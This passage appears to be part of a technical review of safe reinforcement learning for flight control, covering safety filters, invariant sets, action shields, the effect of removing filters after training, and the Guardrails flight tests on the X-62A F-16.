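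The quadrotor's task is to fly a vertical loop with a radius of 1.5 metres, centred 2 metres above the ground, with a full flip on the way round. The top of the loop is at 3.5 metres and the ceiling is at 3 metres, so more than a quarter of the loop is above the ceiling. The reward depends on how closely and smoothly the quadrotor follows the loop and has no safety term, so it encourages the policy to fly above the ceiling.

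The loop takes 2.1 seconds at 4.5 m/s. Halfway up, at 2 metres, the quadrotor is moving straight up. If it cut all thrust there, it would coast another 1.03 metres and peak 3 centimetres above the ceiling, so it must slow down earlier, or turn over and push itself downward. The policy sets the thrust and three rotation rates 50 times a second. The state has ten variables, too many to compute the invariant set on a grid.

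The method starts from a small region where safety is easier to prove. Near a steady hover at 2 metres, a standard linear controller corrects small errors in height, speed and tilt. The *base set* contains states near hover from which this controller keeps the quadrotor inside the set forever. The proof uses a weighted sum of squared errors, which shrinks under the controller while the errors are small enough for the equations to be nearly linear. The set must also lie below the ceiling, and within it the controller must never command more thrust or rotation than the quadrotor can produce. In the experiment, the set extends 49 centimetres above the hover height, to 2.49 metres.

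In the next phase, a *safe-arrival policy* learns to bring the quadrotor into the base set from elsewhere. Its reward is 0.99^N if it arrives after N steps without crossing the ceiling, and zero if it fails. The reward is 0.61 for arriving after one second and 0.37 after two, so the policy learns to arrive safely and, where it can, quickly.

Before each command, software simulates two seconds of the safe-arrival policy from the current state and checks that the quadrotor stays below the ceiling and ends in the base set. States that pass form an invariant set, because the quadrotor can follow the simulated path and then hover indefinitely. The safe-arrival policy is thus a learned backup manoeuvre, and nobody has to verify its network. If the policy is poorly trained, fewer states pass the check, so the quadrotor flies more cautiously but no less safely.

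Training still makes the set much larger. From a sample of states relevant to the loop, a hand-designed recovery controller succeeded 60% of the time and the learned one 84%. Among states just below the ceiling, the figures were 35.5% and 69.3%. With ten variables, there is no exact answer to compare against. At one speed in a simpler lane-keeping task with three variables, a learned policy with three seconds to recover covered 98% of the states that a numerical reachability calculation found safe.

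### The final layer of the policy

The last phase trains the policy that flies the loop. Its final layer is a safety filter, which replaces the network's command with the nearest command u that satisfies

$$\dot m_i(u) + 4\,m_i \ge 0 \quad \text{for } i = 0, 1, \dots, 100.$$

Here m_i is the distance below the ceiling at the i-th point of the simulated recovery, and ṁ_i(u) is the rate at which that distance would change if the quadrotor applied the command u now. If the recovery would pass 10 centimetres below the ceiling, the command may reduce that distance by at most 40 centimetres a second. The permitted rate falls to zero as the distance does.

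A similar condition keeps the end of the recovery inside the base set, and the limits on thrust and rotation bring the total to 110 inequalities. All of them are linear in u, so a standard solver can find the nearest command quickly. The safe-arrival policy's command always satisfies them, so a solution always exists. The training algorithm can differentiate through the layer, so the network can learn how the layer will alter its commands.

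Yun and colleagues prove that if a flight starts in the invariant set, the quadrotor stays below the ceiling at every control step. The proof holds for any weights of the network that flies the loop, including those of an untrained network.

The theorem assumes that the equations are exact and contain no randomness. In the simulated quadrotor, thrust and rotation respond instantly, there is no wind or air resistance, and the policy receives the quadrotor's exact state. Extending the result to the time between control steps requires smooth equations and a fast enough controller. Yun and colleagues met the starting condition by simulating a recovery from each candidate starting state and rejecting the states from which recovery failed.

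The guarantee applies to the whole policy, which is the network and the filter layer together. The network alone had not learned to stay below the ceiling at all. When the team switched off the layer after training, the quadrotor crossed the ceiling on all 1,000 test flights. On average it peaked 49 centimetres above it, almost the full half metre by which the requested loop exceeds the limit.

### Results with one limit and with three

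Yun and colleagues compared their method with seven others. In four of these, the policy had to learn the limit. Three of the four used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, with a small fixed penalty, a large fixed penalty or a Lagrangian multiplier, and the fourth was CPO. The remaining three methods used the model. They were a barrier-function filter, a shield that switches to a recovery policy when necessary, and a version of the team's own method with the hand-designed recovery controller. The team trained each method ten times and flew each resulting policy 1,000 times, from starting positions within 10 centimetres of the planned one along each axis.

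| Method | Flights with no breach | Worst breach | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, penalty of 1 per unsafe step | 47.3% | 0.62 m | 1.00 m |
| SAC, penalty of 1,000 per unsafe step | 99.9% | 0.004 m | 1.14 m |
| SAC with Lagrangian multiplier | 58.6% | 1.79 m | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 70.0% | 2.41 m | 10.62 m |
| Barrier-function filter | 100% | none | 3.71 m |
| Recovery shield | 100% | none | 1.99 m |
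| Yun and colleagues, hand-designed recovery | 100% | none | 1.34 m |
| Yun and colleagues, learned recovery | 100% | none | 0.59 m |

The Lagrangian method and CPO had a budget of zero, which undermines the theory behind Lagrangian training, as described earlier. Their results varied widely between training runs, and each method produced at least one policy that breached the ceiling on every flight.

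The large fixed penalty is a stronger alternative. It breached the ceiling in about one flight in a thousand, by at most 4 millimetres, and it needs no equations. However, its position error was nearly twice that of the best method, and nobody could have known beforehand that a penalty of 1,000 would work so well. The case for the guaranteed methods rests on their proofs, because their 10,000 clean flights alone cannot establish a very low breach rate.

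The guaranteed methods' results differ because some filters could use more of the quadrotor's ability than others. The barrier-function filter could adjust only thrust, although the quadrotor needs to rotate quickly to get away from the ceiling. The recovery shield intervened far below the ceiling, and the task policy had trained without the shield. In the lane-keeping task, the same kind of shield failed on 2.2% of runs, apparently because it switched rapidly back and forth at the boundary.

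The team then added two walls, one metre to either side of the loop's centre, so the limits now cut off the sides of the loop as well as the top. They designed a new base set and retrained both policies. Ten trained policies flew from the same 1,000 starting states, and none breached any of the three limits. The typical position error rose from 0.59 to 0.74 metres, and the orientation error rose from 0.42 to 1.14 radians.

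On one graphics processor, the safe-arrival policy took 40 minutes to train and the loop policy took 12.75 hours. With three limits, the times were 43 minutes and 14.4 hours. The longer loop training improves only performance, since the filter is safe with any network. An ordinary loop-following policy with the filter added afterwards was also safe on every flight, but training with the filter gave errors 41% to 45% lower. Calculating a command took 0.62 milliseconds with one limit and 0.82 with three, well within the 20 milliseconds available, but on a data-centre processor that a small drone could not carry.

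If a pilot moved the ceiling, the safe-arrival policy would still work, provided that the quadrotor was inside the new invariant set at the moment of the change. The model behaves identically at every altitude and has no lower limit, so moving the ceiling is the same as changing the height from which the software measures altitude. Adding a floor or moving the walls closer together would change the problem and might require a new base set and more training. Yun and colleagues did not test limits that change in flight.

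### Choosing only among certified controllers

A filter has to solve an optimization problem before every command. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) avoid this by restricting the policy to a fixed list of feedback controllers, which differ in how strongly they correct errors. The policy repeatedly selects one controller, which steers the quadrotor along a smooth path to a hover.

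If every controller on the list keeps the tracking error inside the same safe set, any sequence of choices does too, including the random choices a learner makes while exploring. In simulation, Tsai and colleagues tried four ways of choosing, one of them completely random, and none led to a breach in 40 flights. Random choice performed worse than the learned policy and switched controllers 987 times per flight on average, compared with 27.

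Their proof left a gap, because it measured the error differently for each controller. A controller that shrinks the error by its own measure can enlarge it by another controller's measure, so a policy that alternates between two stable controllers can drive the aircraft out of the safe set. A later paper by an overlapping team, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, closes the gap with a single measure for all 81 controllers on its list. If the matrix A_i describes how the tracking error e evolves under controller i, the condition is

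$$A_i^{\top} P + P A_i \preceq -Q \quad \text{for every } i,$$

with the same positive definite matrices P and Q throughout. The quantity eᵀPe then shrinks under every controller unless the planned path itself is changing, and the proof allows for a bounded amount of such change. The policy can switch whenever it likes.

Certification narrows the choice of controllers. The 81 certified controllers vary one of their main settings between 0.8 and 1.2 times its normal value. When Tsai and colleagues widened the range to between 0.6 and 1.6, every controller was still stable by itself, but the same calculation no longer produced a common P. They describe this conservatism as the trade-off for a certificate that does not depend on the policy.

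In calm conditions, the policy with the narrower, certified list had a hover error about 12% lower than the one with the wider list. Learning to switch reduced the error by 18%, or only 2.4 millimetres, compared with a single fixed controller.

The larger sacrifice is in what the aircraft can do, because a policy that only adjusts how firmly the quadrotor follows a prescribed path cannot find a new route or decide how to fly a loop under a ceiling, which Yun and colleagues' policy could do. The certificate limits the tracking error rather than the altitude, so it enforces a ceiling only if the planned path stays below it by at least the largest permitted error.

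The proof does not cover delays, errors in the model or commands beyond the motors' limits. In tests with a 60-millisecond sensing delay, the policy with the certified list stayed safe on every flight, while the policy with the wider list stayed safe on only 2%. At 100 milliseconds, every policy failed.

### Two limits on any guarantee

Zhao, Chen and colleagues state that no method can guarantee hard state-wise safety during training without prior knowledge of the dynamics. To see why, suppose two aircraft are climbing towards a ceiling and are identical except that their elevators work in opposite directions. Pushing the stick forward keeps one below the ceiling but sends the other through it, and pulling back does the reverse. Doing nothing sends both through. A learner that has never moved the elevator has no data showing which aircraft it is flying, so its first action will be wrong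 for at least one of them.

The prior knowledge need not be a full set of equations. Zhao, He and colleagues describe a method that assumes only that the dynamics are smooth and that the learner starts with a safe policy. The method learns a model from measurements, stays in the region that the model predicts is safe with high confidence, and enlarges that region as it gathers data. In simulation it improved the control of a balanced pendulum without letting it fall, although it guarantees safety only with high probability. A simulator can also supply the prior knowledge, but that knowledge will include the simulator's errors.

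A controller also can't guarantee that the aircraft stays below the ceiling if gusts have no maximum strength, because a strong enough gust can always push it through. The controller can only make a breach unlikely. Suppose gusts follow a normal distribution and only a gust more than five standard deviations above the mean causes a breach. The chance of a breach is then about one in 3.5 million at each step. An hour at 50 steps a second has 180,000 steps, so if the gusts are independent, the chance of a breach during that hour is about 5%. A margin of six standard deviations reduces that to about 0.02%.

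A hard guarantee is possible again if gusts have a known maximum, but the quadrotor needs more clearance. When climbing at 4.5 m/s, it needs 1.03 metres to stop rising after it cuts its thrust. If a gust can accelerate it upward at 2 m/s², it needs 1.30 metres. The guarantee holds for every gust up to that strength, and the remaining risk is the probability of a stronger one.

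## Agents trained with a safety filter that is later removed

Some engineers want to use a safety filter only during training, to prevent damage from trial and error, and then fly the network alone. A filter takes computing time, needs a model of the aircraft and may need sensor data that a small drone does not have. Without the filter, however, the network has to respect the limits by itself, and it has never experienced the consequences of breaking them. Yun and colleagues' quadrotor crossed its ceiling on every test flight after the team switched off its filter.

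### Viable actions for a hypersonic vehicle

An action shield, like the airspace mask in Bagci and colleagues' mission planner, removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) applies such a shield to a simulated air-breathing vehicle that cruises at 35,000 metres and 2,500 m/s, about eight times the speed of sound. The policy picks one of five angles of attack, from 3 to 15 degrees, and one of four throttle settings, from 25% to 100%. All 20 combinations keep the controls within their range.

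The vehicle has five hard limits. Two keep it between Mach 4 and Mach 15, because the modelled engine gives no thrust outside that range. The other three cap the load factor, the heating rate and the dynamic pressure, which grows with air density and the square of the speed. A "safety box" extends 8,000 metres, 800 m/s and 5 degrees of flight-path angle to either side of the cruise condition. It is a soft limit, so leaving it only reduces the reward.

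Like an aircraft climbing too fast just below its ceiling, a vehicle in a steep dive can be within every limit and already certain to overheat in the thicker air below. Rastgoftar therefore calculates the invariant set in advance, calling the states in it viable. The calculation divides the possible altitudes, speeds, flight-path angles and masses into about 10,000 cells and simulates each action from each cell for one time step. It then removes dead ends, pass by pass:

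$$S_{k+1} = \{\, s \in S_k : \text{some action meets the hard limits and leads to a cell in } S_k \,\}.$$

Suppose every action in cell C overheats the vehicle. The first pass removes C. If every acceptable action in cell B leads to C, the second pass removes B, even though the vehicle breaks no limit there. Cell A, which has one action leading to B and another leading to level flight, stays in the set but loses the action leading to B. When a pass removes nothing, the remaining cells are the viable set. The shield allows only actions that keep the vehicle in the viable set.

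The policy is a table of the estimated future reward for each action in each cell. The shield restricts both the choice of action and the updates to the table. If it didn't restrict the updates, an action's estimate could include rewards that the vehicle could get only by taking a forbidden action next. The policy is also biased toward settings close to the last ones it used, which keeps the controls from jumping, but it can choose a distant setting if the shield allows no nearby one.

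The published result is one simulated flight. It starts with the flight-path angle outside the safety box, returns to the box and stays there without breaking a hard limit. One flight is not enough to establish a failure rate. The viability calculation is also exact only for the grid, because it tests each cell at a single representative point. The grid has 10,000 cells, which gives each of the four variables about ten levels. Even if the altitude levels covered only the safety box, each would be 1,600 metres deep, and air density changes by about a fifth over that height. The training procedure also includes a reset for flights that break a hard limit, which would be unnecessary with an exact shield.

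Rastgoftar keeps the shield on after training, and removing it could be dangerous. The policy never tries forbidden actions during training, so their entries in the table of action values never change. Such tables often start with every entry at zero, and most rewards in this task are negative. If this table started at zero, the forbidden actions would have higher values than most of the allowed ones, and the policy could choose them once the shield was removed.

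Guidance software can also impose such limits directly, without learning. *Method for Constrained Computational Guidance and Control with Application to Hypersonic Entry* (Palmer and Rao, 2026) describes software that plans a reusable launch vehicle's descent by solving an optimization problem with limits on heating, dynamic pressure and acceleration, then solves it again every 15 seconds from the vehicle's current state. The best trajectory stays at the heating limit for about a quarter of the descent, which leaves no margin for error. When the simulated air density differed from the model's, typically by about 1%, an earlier version of the method broke the heating limit in all 1,000 trials. Adding a term that rewards distance from the limit, once the vehicle is within 10% of it, prevented every breach. In the better of two versions, this reduced the sideways reach of the descent by only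 0.1 degrees of latitude out of 34.

### 880 agents tested with the filter on and off

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran the foundational experiment on removing a filter, reported in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. An ablation study removes parts of a system one at a time to measure what each contributes. The team trained 880 agents (policies) in 88 configurations, with ten random seeds each, then tested every agent 100 times with and without the filter.

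The three tasks involved a pendulum and spacecraft, not aircraft. In the first, the agent keeps a pendulum within one radian (57 degrees) of upright. The other two are two- and three-dimensional versions of the same task, in which a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and must arrive within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres to 0.24 m/s at 20 metres.

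The team compared four kinds of filter. An *explicit* filter uses a formula for the invariant set, while an *implicit* one simulates a backup controller. Either kind can respond to an unsafe action by handing control to the backup controller (*simplex*) or by making the smallest correction that satisfies a barrier condition (*active set invariance*). The docking tasks used all four combinations, and the pendulum used only the implicit simplex filter.

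Some agents trained without a filter, with or without a penalty for breaking a limit. Others trained with a filter, with or without a penalty each time it intervened. A last group also trained with a filter, but its training data contained the filter's corrected actions in place of the agents' own. The team repeated these configurations with two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC.

Hamilton and colleagues concluded that agents sometimes come to depend on the filter. The table gives the share of test runs that ended in a successful docking for PPO agents trained with a simplex filter.

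| Task and filter | Penalty for interventions | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking, implicit | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking, implicit | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking, implicit | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking, implicit | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| 2D docking, explicit | No | 85% | 83% |
| 2D docking, explicit | Yes | 88% | 89% |

The first row shows clear dependence on the filter, and the second shows that a penalty does not always prevent it. Different agents became dependent under different random seeds.

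The agents in the fifth row could dock without the filter, but they broke the speed limit to do it. During runs with the filter on, it intervened on an average of 242 of 349 steps. Without it, the same agents broke a limit on 155 of 230 steps. Their runs lasted 230 seconds on average, whereas a spacecraft that started 125 metres away and obeyed the speed limit would need at least 310 seconds. They had learned to dock by speeding and relied on the filter to slow them down. Agents trained with the penalty did far better without the filter, breaking a limit on an average of 1.2 of about 700 steps per run, but they still did not obey the limits at every step.

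In the pendulum experiments, SAC agents trained with a filter and no penalty almost never needed it, and their runs without it lasted an average of 199.8 out of 200 steps. The reported mean and spread are consistent with 999 complete runs and one that failed after seven steps. A test with fewer runs could easily have missed this dependence on the filter. The dependence was obvious in PPO agents trained on the filter's corrected actions, which kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the filter but for an average of 65 without it.

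Overall, the agents that performed best without a filter had also trained without one and were penalized for breaking limits. For training that has to be safe throughout, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a filter and penalizing the agent when the filter intervenes. They found the explicit simplex filter the most reliable. It acts only at the last moment, which they think gives the agent more varied experience.

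### How a policy comes to rely on a filter

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, describe the main cause, which they call action aliasing. Suppose an aircraft is near its ceiling and the filter allows a climb of at most 3 m/s. Whether the policy outputs a climb rate of 5 or 50 m/s, the aircraft climbs at 3 m/s and the reward is the same, so training does not steer the policy toward the smaller value. The difference matters only after someone removes the filter.

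The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the correction:

$$r' = r - w\,\lVert a - \Phi(s,a) \rVert,$$

where a is the proposed action, Φ(s,a) is the action that the filter allows and w is a positive weight. With w = 0.1, the request for 5 m/s loses 0.2 and the request for 50 m/s loses 4.7. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which proportional penalties often gave better results than constant ones or none.

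This penalty is easier to set than a penalty for breaking a limit, which has to outweigh whatever the policy gains by breaking it. The filter already prevents that gain. If the policy proposes the action the filter would have substituted, the aircraft flies the same way and the policy avoids the penalty, so in theory any positive weight makes that the better choice. A learner with limited data may still fail to learn to propose that action, as the second row of the table shows.

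Aliasing can also stop a policy from learning its task. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a cart-pole test, in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. Four of ten training runs without a penalty made no progress from the start. With a penalty and a critic (the network that estimates future reward) trained on the proposed actions, no runs stalled. With the same penalty but a critic trained on the corrected actions, one run in ten stalled.

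The filter also keeps the aircraft away from dangerous states, so the policy never practises recovering from them. Penalising the policy when the filter intervenes does not fix this. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained policies with a filter and then tested them without it, in simulations where robots cross an arena with obstacles. In the hardest setting, with three robots and four obstacles, ordinary SAC policies reached every goal but collided in 98.3% of episodes. Adding a penalty for interventions and a reward for keeping clear of obstacles cut the collision rate to 44%, but the robots then reached only 11% of their goals.

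The team's own method deals with both causes. Its learning algorithm uses only the actions that the robots carried out, so it never overvalues a proposal that the filter corrected. This change alone reduced collisions to 8%. The method also generates artificial states in which robots are about to collide, runs the filter on each one, and trains the network to copy the filter's output. This step, called distillation, needs no dangerous driving or flying. With both parts, the policies had no collisions in 300 episodes of the hardest setting, and none in 1,800 across all six settings with local sensing. The robots reached 93% of their goals in the hardest setting, close to the 95% that the filter itself achieved.

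Gadipudi and colleagues also prove how far such a policy can stray. If it never approaches a limit faster than the filter would allow by more than ν, then

$$h \ge -\frac{\nu}{\alpha},$$

where h is the distance left before the limit and α sets how quickly the filter lets that distance shrink. In Yun and colleagues' quadrotor, α was 4 per second. With that value, a policy that exceeds the permitted rate by at most 0.2 m/s can cross the limit by no more than 5 centimetres, however long it flies. A safety margin of that size would be enough to prevent a real breach.

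The theorem applies to vehicles whose velocity the policy sets directly. An aircraft can change its velocity only by accelerating, which adds an error to the proof that can use up most of the margin, so the team relied on tests. Zero collisions in 300 episodes is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. When policies trained with three robots steered 16 without retraining, 7% of episodes had a collision. The team also flew up to five Crazyflie quadrotors at once, at a fixed height and with no filter. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without touching anything.

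### An ablation that removed the shield from the start

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, May 2026) reports a newer ablation. Its policies choose a control input and how long to hold it before the next update, since longer intervals save computing and communication. When the predicted tilt at the next update is too large, a shield substitutes a standard linear controller and the shortest interval, and the policy loses 100 points of reward.

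Without the shield and its penalty, the average interval fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a cart-pole and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. The quadrotor's sideways drift tripled. Each figure is an average over three training seeds. The policies without a shield appear never to have had one, so the comparison measures the shield's combined benefit in training and flight. Hamilton and colleagues instead measured the effect of removing a filter from a policy that had trained with it.

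How often the shield intervened is better evidence of whether the policies depended on it. The shield never acted in the standard tests of policies trained with SAC, so those flights would have gone the same way without it. The agents that Squires and colleagues trained with an override likewise learned to avoid triggering it. The shield did act on about 2% of decisions by the planar quadrotor policies trained with another algorithm, DQN, so removing it would have changed those flights.

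Haroon and colleagues also trained policies with a Lagrangian penalty based on the same tilt prediction. On the planar quadrotor, these policies exceeded the tilt threshold on 35% of time steps. The researchers list the shielded policies' rate as zero "by construction", although they say in the appendix that the proof does not by itself guarantee that the tilt stays below the threshold. The results were less favourable to the shield on a quadrotor moving in three dimensions, where the Lagrangian policy had no violations and matched the shielded one. A policy without a shield kept the same interval there but had roughly twice the attitude errors.

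Several other papers advise against removing the filter. Oh and colleagues prove that a policy trained and flown with the same sufficiently permissive filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the constraints in mind, so removing the filter need not improve performance. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls using the same filter in training and deployment "critical", because the policy learns to cooperate with it. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) also says that a shield must stay in place, and adds that a common type of switch is unsafe even then. This switch hands over to the backup controller only when it predicts that the main controller will break a limit within a fixed time, and by then the backup may be unable to prevent the breach.

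### When the aircraft differs from the simulator

Lagrangian training has a similar weakness, because the multiplier λ corrects the policy only while training continues. Suppose a policy is allowed an average of 2 seconds of overspeed per flight and meets that limit exactly in the simulator. The real aircraft has less drag, and the average rises to 3 seconds. If this happened during training, λ would increase until the average was back at 2, but the network's weights are fixed in service, so the average stays at 3.

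The best policy for a CMDP is especially vulnerable because it usually uses its whole constraint budget, so any change for the worse puts it over the limit. Palmer and Rao's earlier guidance method failed for much the same reason, even though it re-solved its problem throughout the descent.

Less obviously, a policy can overshoot an altitude limit because the real aircraft is lighter than the simulated one. Suppose a policy has learned to start levelling off 255 metres below a ceiling when climbing at 50 m/s. It lowers the angle of attack until lift is half the weight, so the aircraft accelerates downward at 0.5 g. Late in a real flight, the aircraft has burned fuel and weighs 20% less than the simulated one. At the same speed and angle of attack, its wings produce the same lift, but this is now 62.5% of its weight. The downward acceleration is only 0.375 g, so the aircraft needs 340 metres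 to level off and overshoots the ceiling by about 85 metres.

Haroon and colleagues tested shielded policies on vehicles up to 30% lighter or heavier than in training. The cart-pole's shield acted on well under 1% of decisions at the normal mass but on 13.9% with 30% less mass, where the average interval also fell by 37%. A policy can therefore seem not to need its shield in the simulator but rely on it heavily on a different vehicle. The three-dimensional quadrotor showed no such change over the same range of masses. These tests used one training seed and did not measure results without the shield.

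Training with masses that varied by up to 40% removed the cart-pole's sensitivity to mass, with little loss of performance in normal conditions. Engineers can also vary an aircraft's weight, the wind and the sensor delay during training. A policy that meets its limits on average across these conditions can still breach them in the hard ones, and it is untested in any condition the engineers left out.

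### When the pilot sets a new limit

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that most methods fix their constraints at design time and assume they stay valid after deployment. A policy trained only under a fixed 3,000-metre ceiling cannot respond when a pilot asks for a limit of 2,500 metres.

Retraining is the most direct solution, but it is slow. Yun and colleagues' quadrotor needed about 15 hours of training after the team added two walls. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) tries to shorten retraining by first training on a family of simulated tasks and then adapting to a new task in the real world, with every intermediate policy meeting the constraint. But the constraint is still a CMDP budget, and the method needs practice on the new task. The method could suit an operator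 who changes a limit for a whole season, but not a crew that receives a new ceiling in mid-flight.

A policy that takes the limit as an input can respond immediately when the limit changes. Haroon and colleagues trained one network with the weight on longer update intervals as an input. On the three simpler tasks, its intervals were within 1% to 8% of those from networks trained separately for each weight. But the weight expresses a preference rather than a limit, and they tested the network on the same 11 weights they used in training.

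Safety limits are harder to handle this way, because a network that receives a limit as an input still has to learn to stay within it. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains policies that adjust to different cost budgets without changing the network's weights. *CORMA* (2026) tested policies on combinations of several budgets that were only slightly different from those in training. A standard sequence model that received the budgets as inputs earned high rewards but did not reliably stay within the new combinations. A version of the paper's own model without its separate treatment of each constraint met the limits on only two of nine tasks, while the full model adapted better.

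For a ceiling, engineers can make this easier by giving the network the aircraft's distance below the ceiling as well as its altitude. A new ceiling then produces distances that the network was trained on. This works less well for a new load-factor limit, which changes how early the aircraft must start levelling off.

The limit is a number in the filter's check, so the filter can read it at run time. In the inequality for a climbing aircraft, a new value of z_max takes effect at the next time step. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) generalizes this idea by rebuilding its constraints at every decision from current and predicted conditions. It guarantees that each action satisfies the rebuilt constraints, assuming they correctly express the intended limit. If a pilot enters a ceiling in feet and the software reads it as metres,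 the filter will enforce the wrong ceiling. The filter's model of the aircraft can also be wrong, as flight tests on an F-16 showed.

Changing the limit takes more work when engineers have computed the invariant set in advance. For the hypersonic vehicle, a new load-factor limit would require repeating the pruning with about 200,000 simulated steps, which is a small job for a modern computer. If the new limit is stricter, the policy can choose the best of the remaining actions, but its estimates of future reward will be out of date. If the limit is looser, the shield will allow actions that the policy has never tried, and their table entries will be meaningless.

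The vehicle may also be outside the new viable set when the limit changes, which leaves the shield with no allowed action. Palmer and Rao's guidance method has the same problem, because its optimization has no solution once the vehicle is past a limit. In their simulations, the software kept following its last valid plan until it could find a new one.

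## Pilot-set limits enforced in flight on an F-16

A safety filter that reads its limits at run time can enforce limits that nobody knew when the controller was designed. In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested one such filter, Guardrails, on the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified to test experimental flight-control software. A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits. The team published the results in March 2026. As far as they know, no full-size fixed-wing aircraft had flown with a barrier-function filter before.

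### Predicting the backup manoeuvre

Guardrails needs a model of the aircraft, a formula for the distance to each limit, and a backup manoeuvre. On the VISTA, the backup is a 180-degree level turn in whichever direction is shorter. The turn takes the aircraft away from an airspace boundary and holds altitude, which keeps the aircraft between a floor and a ceiling.

The software repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's present state and finds the smallest margin along the predicted path. That margin is the barrier function:

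$$h(s) = \min\Big\{\min_{0 \le \tau \le T} m(s_\tau),\; m_b(s_T)\Big\}.$$

Here s_τ is the predicted state after τ seconds of the backup manoeuvre, m is the margin to the nearest limit, and T is the length of the prediction. The last term, m_b, is non-negative only if the manoeuvre ends in a state known to be safe, here one where the turn is complete. When h is zero or more, the aircraft can fly the whole manoeuvre from its current state without breaching a limit. The states where this is true form an invariant set, as with Yun and colleagues' quadrotor.

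Suppose the aircraft is climbing at 100 feet a second towards a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and the backup levels it off by accelerating it downward at 0.5 g. The aircraft gains about 310 feet before it levels off. At 21,890 feet, the predicted peak is 22,200 feet, so h is 500 feet. At 22,340 feet, the predicted peak is 22,650 feet, so h is only 50 feet, although the aircraft is still 360 feet below the ceiling.

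For an airspace boundary, the margin depends on the radius of the turn:

$$R = \frac{V^2}{g \tan\phi},$$

where V is the airspeed and φ the bank angle. At 200 m/s, a 45-degree bank gives a radius of about 4.1 kilometres. A steeper bank tightens the turn but raises the load factor. A limit of 4 g allows a level turn at up to 75.5 degrees of bank, with a radius of about 1.05 kilometres. If the crew lowered the limit to 2 g, the steepest level turn would be at 60 degrees and the radius would grow to 2.35 kilometres. The aircraft would then have to turn away from the boundary much earlier, even though the boundary had not moved.

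### Blending two commands

Some older systems take control away from the pilot completely when a limit is near. Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

$$u = (1-w)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + w\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad w = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}.$$

The command u consists of a roll rate and a load factor, and the constant β sets how quickly the backup's weight w falls as the margin grows. If β is 0.01 per foot, w is 0.007 at a margin of 500 feet and 0.61 at 50 feet. If the pilot commands 2 g and the backup commands 0.5 g, the aircraft receives 1.99 g at a margin of 500 feet, which the pilot could not tell from 2 g. It receives 1.09 g at 50 feet and the backup's 0.5 g at zero.

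The same blend had already worked on a much smaller aircraft. *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (Singletary, Swann and colleagues, 2022) describes a drone that a human pilot flew at more than 100 km/h inside a virtual box. The drone's backup manoeuvre was to stop and hover, and the filter ran on a 10-gram microcontroller.

Blending suits small computers because it needs only the value of h. A filter that searches for the nearest safe command, like the one in Yun and colleagues' quadrotor, must also compute how a small change in each state variable would alter the predicted path. For an aircraft model with eight variables, that means solving 72 differential equations at every step, according to *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025). Blending requires only the eight that describe the backup manoeuvre.

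### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem behind Guardrails states that h stays non-negative if it starts non-negative. Since h changes continuously, the aircraft must reach a state where h is zero before it can leave the invariant set. At that point w is 1, so the pilot's command has no weight and the aircraft flies the backup manoeuvre, which keeps it inside the set. The result therefore holds however hard the pilot tries to break the limit. The blend also respects the aircraft's control limits, because any mixture of two permitted commands lies between them.

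The theorem requires the final state of the backup manoeuvre to be safe indefinitely. After a 180-degree turn, an aircraft can fly away from a single straight boundary forever, but inside a closed area it will eventually reach the opposite side. Van Wijk and colleagues avoid this in their simulations with a backup that keeps circling, and require the whole circle to lie inside the boundary.

The model must also predict the manoeuvre correctly. The VISTA's model treats the aircraft as a point flying in still air with no angle of attack or sideslip. It assumes that roll rate and load factor follow commands with a simple lag, and it does not predict changes in airspeed.

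These simplifications could matter considerably in wind. At 200 m/s and 45 degrees of bank, the aircraft takes about 32 seconds to turn through the first 90 degrees. In that time, a 20 m/s wind blowing towards the boundary would carry it about 640 metres closer. The software keeps updating its prediction during the turn, but every update leaves out the drift still to come. An engineer could add a margin for the strongest expected wind, but the aircraft would then turn away earlier on calm days too.

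Hard turns slow an aircraft, and the lift its wings can produce falls with the square of its speed. At half the speed, they can produce only a quarter of the lift, which may be too little for the predicted turn. Singletary and colleagues report rapid speed losses in some tests and suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent them.

### The flight tests

The team made five flights from Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024 and completed all 14 planned test points. The table describes the main types of test.

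| Limits in force | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor of 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard, asking for far more than 4 g | Command stayed within the limits, but the measured load factor went slightly past them |
| Floor of 18,700 ft and ceiling of 22,700 ft | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then to descend through the floor | Both limits held |
| Airspace boundary | Flew straight at it, then kept rolling towards it | Aircraft turned and flew parallel to the boundary |
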